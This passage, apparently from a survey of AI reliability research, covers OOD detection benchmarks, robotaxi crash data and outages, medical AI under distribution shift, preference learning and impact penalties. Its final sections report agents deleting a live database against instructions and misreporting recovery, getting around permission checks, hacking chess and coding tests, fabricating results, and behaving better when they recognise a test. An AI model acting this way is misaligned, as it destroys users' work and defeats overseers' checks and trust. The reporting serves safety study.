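*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest densities, and corrected for this by taking each image's complexity into account. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log density that a model *p* gives to images from a distribution *q* into two parts:

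average log p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

KL(*q*‖*p*) measures how far *q* is from the model, and the entropy H(*q*) measures how varied the images from *q* are. House numbers are further from the model than CIFAR-10 photographs are, but they are much less varied, which can outweigh the greater distance. Dividing the model's density by a second model's density cancels the entropy term, which helps explain why detectors based on such ratios work better.

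Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that the house numbers lie in regions of high density that contain almost no total probability, so the model never generates such images. Other researchers blame errors in the models' estimates, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026). *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved.

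### Forty methods on the same tests

By 2022 researchers had published hundreds of papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, often using different datasets. Some had tuned their detectors on their test images. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) compared 35 methods on the same tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to about 40 methods, added larger tests on ImageNet and kept the tuning images separate from the test images.

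The benchmark separates near OOD from far OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets contain similar photographs of other objects, while the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Dividing the sets by content was too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Zhang and colleagues called a set "near" if detectors did badly on it. Low scores on ImageNet's near sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were chosen, but they still show what detectors cannot do.

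The table gives AUROC for some of the methods. ASH removes some of the network's internal signals before computing a score, and AugMix trains the classifier on blends of altered copies of each image.

| Method and year | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (2016) | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Temperature scaling (2017) | 88.1% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
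| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Outlier exposure (2018) | 94.8% | 96.0% | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (2023) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ASH with AugMix (2023) | – | – | 82.2% | 96.1% |

On far ImageNet images, the best score closes 73% of the gap between the 2016 baseline and 100%. On near images, it closes only 26%, and most of that gain came from changing how the classifier was trained rather than from the detector.

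Newer methods did not beat the baseline consistently. Of the 19 other detectors that work on an already trained classifier, four beat it on near images for CIFAR-10. Of the 18 tested on ImageNet, six beat it on near images. Temperature scaling, the simple calibration method from 2017, was the only one of the 19 to beat the baseline on all four near tests in the benchmark, by 0.06 to 1.1 percentage points. ASH was the best of the group on ImageNet but among the worst on CIFAR-10. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) suggests a fundamental trade-off between detecting near and far inputs, so that no single method does best at both.

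Outlier exposure beat the baseline on every near test where Zhang and colleagues tried it, but its training outliers resembled one of the near test sets. On the far sets for CIFAR-100, which looked quite different, it scored 81.4%, while a distance method that used no outliers scored 82.9%. For ImageNet, the team had difficulty finding outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

Detectors also mistake unfamiliar picture quality for unfamiliar objects. A classifier should still try to label a blurred photograph of a dog. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred, redrawn and newly collected images of known categories as familiar, the baseline's score on near ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and the best combination they tested reached 69.7%. A system that refuses every input its detector flags would refuse many that it could have classified correctly. The awareness question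 therefore conflicts with the adaptation question in the same call, which was about building systems that keep working after a change.

### The objection that detectors measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scoring rules cannot fix these problems. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own categories apart. Its features can show that an input is unusual in those respects, and its probabilities can show that the right label is uncertain, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

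In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The network was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7% at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, barely better than guessing.

A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier has good reason to be uncertain which label to choose, even though the photograph is familiar. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs scored only about 60% at separating such photographs from unfamiliar ones. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

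Li and colleagues tested how much of the error a better detector could remove by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Real detectors don't have such labels. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the hardest cases, and an error of over 5% remained with a very large model trained on internet-scale data. The oracle draws only a flat boundary, so a more flexible classifier might do better. Using only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images lowered the score on others.

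Li and colleagues make a similar objection to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that *x* is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(*x* | unfamiliar)/p(*x*), and a generative model supplies only the denominator. A model that describes the familiar data better can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 86%. A terrible model, centred far below zero, rates higher values as stranger and has an AUROC of 92%.

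They also tested some popular fixes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new categories but cut accuracy on shifted images by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things similar to the examples in it. For example, a network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to do better than others but need complete and accurate labels.

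### What defenders can answer

Zhang and Wischik had partly answered the critique before it appeared, arguing in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that dividing one density by another is a principled method and not just a patch. This is close to the ratio that Li and colleagues want. But someone still has to choose the second density, which represents every unfamiliar input the system might meet. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes the various ratio methods as different choices of this density. The learnability theorems discussed earlier imply that no choice can suit every situation.

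Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents that had scored 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar category, memos, was in the training data, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 91.1%.

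This defends detectors only a little. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same fault. The check flagged one pair, which Balachandran attributes to that pair's difficulty, so the fault probably doesn't explain the low scores on OpenOOD. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with labelled examples of both groups scored between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such labels matched it. Balachandran presents the work as a complement to the critique, not a rebuttal.

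A stronger defence is that detectors may be useful for another purpose. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined", because some researchers want to detect new categories while others want to detect any input on which the model will fail. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to the second goal, since a medical system that is unsure about an ordinary scan should also ask a doctor. This defence answers the complaint about photographs with several objects, but not the one about dogs that a network confidently labels as cats.

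The critique is most convincing for near OOD, where seven years of new detectors had gained little. It is less convincing as a claim that detectors aren't useful, since scores of 96% on far images show that answering the "wrong" question often gives the right answer. Models trained on broader data also learn more of the features that a detector needs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier built on DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, detected both near and far images better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP was clearly better only on far images. Li and colleagues agree that such training generally helps, but found that the hardest errors decrease extremely slowly as models grow.

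### Unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still defines an unfamiliar input as one that differs from the training distribution, and it includes rare cases and adversarial inputs among the dangers. Researchers often compare inputs with a narrower dataset that they can examine instead of the full training data, such as the data a company used to fine-tune a general model for one task.

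The general model can then stand in for everything else, as in the 2024 work on fine-tuned language models. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on claims. A new claim has a probability of 2^−60 under the general model and 2^−40 under the fine-tuned one, while a short everyday sentence has 2^−20 under both. The fine-tuned model's probabilities alone would rank the everyday sentence as more familiar than the claim, the same error that occurred with Glow and house numbers. Dividing the fine-tuned model's probability by the general model's gives 2^20 for the claim and 1 for the sentence, which correctly ranks the claim as more familiar.

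Other researchers use the term for different tasks. *OODBench* (2026) tests how well models that handle both images and text perform on out-of-distribution data, not whether they can detect it. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies detection to the behaviour of language models. It notes that earlier safety work of this kind dealt almost exclusively with jailbreaks and backdoors, and argues for covering other failures, such as a model misreporting what a software tool returned. It reasons that safety training covers only some situations, so a monitor should recognise when a model is outside them.

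Li and colleagues' objection also applies to this use, because an unusual request is not necessarily harmful. Such a monitor may rate a chemistry student's question written in a rare dialect as more unusual than an attacker's forbidden request disguised as ordinary homework.

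## Driverless cars and medical AI, the applications the workshops had in mind

All three calls for papers gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples of systems that had to be reliable. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so researchers can count crashes on real roads instead of inferring reliability from benchmarks. By June 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to its published safety data.

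### Crashes per mile, and the choice of baseline

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies and human drivers report different incidents. Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report any physical contact, and one company reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported.

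Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, handled this by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

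Waymo's own comparison covers more miles and focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It uses the method of a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table breaks down the injury crashes.

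| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. In the IIHS data, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

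The human baseline is the weakest part of these comparisons. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the police count by 1.47. Without that correction, Waymo's rate is still about 3.6 times the IIHS rate, and most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography. The IIHS rate is an average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This weighting is reasonable because busy streets are more dangerous for everyone, but the adjustment is very large.

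A harsher test compares Waymo's own injury rate, 0.67, with the unadjusted IIHS rate for human drivers in all the cities together, 1.49. It counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only those human crashes that reached the police, and Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also show an advantage for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers, and that the advantage was nearly as large over people driving recent models.

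The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The data on deaths are limited. Human drivers in the IIHS data had one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet of average human drivers would also have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

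### Choosing the roads

The 2016 calls included the question of how a system can keep working after a large change in its environment. Waymo mostly avoids such changes by choosing the environment its cars drive in. Engineers class the cars as Level 4, meaning they do all the driving without supervision, but only within stated limits on place and conditions. During the IIHS study the driverless cars stayed off freeways, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow.

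In the terms used for distribution shift, Waymo keeps p\* close to p₀ by refusing trips outside p₀, then gradually widens the limits. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and it added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. This works well as engineering but leaves the research question open. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the next city.

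Restricting where driverless cars operate doesn't rule out rare events in those places. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise ended driverless operation that month, and Teoh and colleagues blame this collision and one other for shutting down whole programmes.

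Using different kinds of sensor protects against some unfamiliar inputs. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Heavy rain that degrades both sensors would make their misses no longer independent, so that figure wouldn't hold. Shared causes of error undermine estimates of error made without labels in the same way. Extra sensors also don't help when the car's software detects its surroundings correctly but chooses the wrong action.

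### When every car asks for help at once

When a Waymo car is uncertain, it can request advice from a person in a remote centre. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that this person does not take over the driving. This is close to what the workshops meant by awareness, since the car detects a doubtful case, waits and defers to a human.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to far exceed the usual number, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's regulator,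 Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on.

During a December power outage in San Francisco, people had to move more than 60 stalled Waymo robotaxis by hand, and video played at a city hearing showed fire trucks stuck behind others (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

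Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A simple calculation supports his view. If 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, four people can keep up. If dark traffic signals make each car ask every six minutes, the same job takes 67 people. Asking for help works when requests are rare and independent, but a large change in the environment makes every car need help at once. Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often.

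The instruction to "act conservatively" is incomplete because the safe action depends on what is happening around the car. The Cruise car should have stopped, but stopping was the wrong choice for many of the Waymo cars.

### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo also releases software in stages, so that a fault can show up before it reaches every car. A version from August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software already had a rule against blocking buses, and with the new predictions it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

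The staged release did not catch the fault. Most of the fleet received the new version in mid-September, before the first known incident on 22 September. The shift came from inside the system, not from anything unusual about the buses. Engineers had changed one component, so an older rule began to receive different predictions.

Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November and said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update, and wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This would have further limited where and when the cars operate. A year later NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal,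 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

In at least one of the later cases, the software worked as intended. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

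### Why crash records cannot credit a method

Crash records show outcomes over distances that no benchmark could simulate convincingly, but they are weak evidence about causes. Waymo pools all its software versions in the comparison because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the advantage comes from better neural networks and how much from lidar, remote help, easy roads or the absence of drunk driving. Outsiders also can't check whether work on distribution shift contributed.

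The records also cover only one company, Waymo. Other companies don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's average doesn't include Cruise's failure. Few people try to fool the cars with altered road signs, so a low crash rate is little evidence of how the cars handle adversarial examples.

### X-rays and sepsis alerts at new hospitals

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can log every mile and update every car within two weeks. A company that sells medical software has much less control, because its customers have different patients, machines and record systems.

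In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study in *PLOS Medicine* of neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUROC measures how well a network ranks images with pneumonia above images without it.

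The networks could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's. They could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test set, but this shortcut would not help when all the images came from a single new hospital.

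In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues found a larger drop in a product already in wide use. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong's team checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

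Wong's team and Epic defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. This resembles Waymo's limits on where its cars drive, because each model only has to work at the hospital whose patients it was trained on.

### Checking medical AI after release

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect when it declines. Recalls give a rough indication of problems. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that year that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. But some recalls are for faults unrelated to any shift in the data, and errors that nobody notices don't lead to recalls.

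Counting a medical model's mistakes is difficult because its warnings change what happens next. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent 20 of those cases, the records show only 20 correct warnings, and its warnings look half as accurate as they were. This problem fits the first workshop's question about data that depends on the system's own behaviour.

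In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues monitored the inputs instead, using the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their method detected changes in the mix of patients and in laboratory tests without using patient outcomes. Retraining after an alarm improved predictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study replayed old records, so it doesn't show how a hospital would cope with the alarms. A change in inputs is also only a sign that errors may have increased, since even two hospitals with identical scans can have very different error rates.

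### Surgical robots

Automated surgical assistants have progressed much less than driverless cars. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale of autonomy from 1 to 5, 86% were at level 1, where the surgeon stays in control throughout. Three reached level 3, where the robot can carry out parts of a procedure under supervision.

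Laboratory systems can do more. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help. It had learned from recordings of people doing the same task, and it corrected some of its own mistakes. Eight successes in eight attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. The team used organs removed from the animals, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or serious bleeding.

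## Objectives, side effects and human monitoring in AI agents

The Johns Hopkins surgical robot learned its task from recordings of people doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the leading approach to value learning in 2016, relied on similar evidence. A program takes a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. A robot can then pursue the same reward in a new room, where copying the person's exact movements would fail.

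A person's behaviour alone seldom shows what they wanted. Someone who walks around a vase may care about the vase or may just like that side of the room. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested treating value learning as a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both aim for the same reward, so the robot does better by finding out what the person wants. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach could also help with side effects, but that practical systems were a long way off.

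### Learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and few people could steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people only to recognise good behaviour. A person watches two one- to two-second clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain these choices, while the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward. The next clips show the agent's new behaviour.

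The predictor adds up its rewards over each clip. If the totals are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R_A / (e^R_A + e^R_B)

Suppose clip A shows a simulated robot halfway through a backflip and has a total of 2, while clip B shows it lying on its back and has a total of 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training moves the two totals slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the totals closer together, almost three times as hard.

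People also sometimes choose the worse clip by mistake, even when the better one is obvious. When the clips' totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single mistake could distort the predictor badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which gives each clip at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

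The agents learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks from 15 minutes to five hours of human feedback, which covered less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. The agents never saw the true reward, whereas in the experiment that Amodei and colleagues had proposed for scarce human judgement, the agent would see it on 10% of episodes.

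Language model developers adopted the method, asking people to compare pairs of written answers instead of clips. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers still use comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists choosing between responses as one of the tasks the company pays workers to do. Training also aims at values set out in a written constitution.

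The method does not settle how a system should act while it is unsure what its users want, a question raised in the second call. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and showed people the clips on which the predictions differed most, but choosing clips this way made learning worse on some tasks. The agent pursued the average prediction and took no extra care where the predictions differed.

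A predictor that fits past comparisons can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared. Training makes this worse because it steers the agent towards whatever the predictor scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by collecting new comparisons throughout training, but developers cannot do so for every situation a released system will meet. Users also want different things, and a single reward function cannot represent their disagreements.

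### Impact penalties in toy worlds

Side effects had no such widely adopted method. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalising an agent's influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. The paper considered an existing measure called empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or leave it alone. Penalising empowerment could also give a robot a reason to break a vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

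Researchers tested better penalties in simple artificial worlds. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of eight small grid environments. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward does not depend on what happens to the box, but a hidden score does. Two standard learning algorithms of the time failed to solve the eight environments satisfactorily.

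Later penalties compared what an agent could still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved by waiting. In the version by Alexander Turner and colleagues, the agent receives some extra goals, which it never has to pursue, and pays

penalty = average over *i* of |Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) − Q_*i*(*s*, wait)|

Here Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* if it first took action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the only extra goal needs the box in the middle of the room, and its value is 8 if the agent waits. Pushing the box into the corner lowers that value to 0, for a penalty of 8, while pushing it somewhere retrievable lowers the value to 7, for a penalty of 1. The agent therefore prefers the second route without having been told that boxes matter.

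In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested the penalty in SafeLife, a larger set of grid worlds in which careless agents wreck growing patterns of cells. With a penalty based on just one randomly generated extra goal, the agent finished its tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

The penalty is hard to use outside such worlds. Someone has to define what counts as waiting, and the agent has to estimate how each action affects goals it has never pursued. Almost every useful action an assistant takes on an office computer also changes what it can do later. The penalty for deleting old files is the same whether or not a user asked the assistant to delete them.

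### Practice in simulation, permission in use

Researchers gave safe exploration a clear mathematical form, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, tested this with simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. But an agent that starts out knowing nothing about hazards usually has to hit some to learn what they are, and a limit on the average cost does not rule out a single disaster.

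Simulation makes exploration safer, because a simulated crash harms nobody. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block using about 100 years' worth of simulated practice, varying friction, sizes and colours at random so that the skill would carry over to the physical hand. Language models need less exploration because they learn much of what they know from text, and developers can let them practise on isolated computers. Simulation turns safe exploration partly into a problem of distribution shift, because the agent must then work in a world that differs from the simulator.

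Once an agent is in use, developers rely mainly on permission rules, which specify the files it may open and the commands it may run without approval. Such rules need no general measure of impact, and a company can change them without retraining the model, but they work only if software enforces them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing without his approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those used in development, which would have limited the damage to a test copy.

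Agents sometimes get around enforced rules too. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases and workarounds of safety classifiers together made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. In all of them, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The cleaning robot in the 2016 example knocks over the vase for the same reason.

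Nobody knows how common such damage is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 622 describe destructive actions. A language model sorted the complaints and rated 3.4% of them as severe and 41% as causing no real damage. Nobody verified the complaints, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

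### How often models cheat

In 2016, most examples of reward hacking came from games and thought experiments. Evaluators now measure it in commercial models. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. Anthropic gave its models coding problems with no honest solution, and *Reward Hacking* summarises the results from the company's April 2026 system card. The security company Gray Swan tests agents on 25 scenarios. The table's figures come from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

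| Test | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against a stronger program | o1-preview | 36% |
| | o3 | 88% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% (37.5% with a warning not to cheat) |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% (20.0% with a warning) |
| Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
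| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Cheating rates are comparable only within the same test. Models cannot succeed at the chess and coding tests without cheating, so they have more incentive to cheat than in ordinary work. Warnings do not always reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of runs without a warning and 31.6% with one.

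Evaluators also define cheating differently. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but Amodei and colleagues would probably have called it a side effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system while staying within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models cheated in some runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task made impossible by a configuration error, in which the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off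 a security alert. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is some evidence against the suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that stronger agents would hack their rewards more, although five models are too few to settle it.

Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. OpenAI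 acknowledges in its system card, as quoted by Research & Development World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

A low rate of misbehaviour can be misleading if a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when one added line told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment built as obvious bait. METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and wrote that a sharp drop in such behaviour could mean that models had learned to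 hide it.

### Whether a model follows its grader

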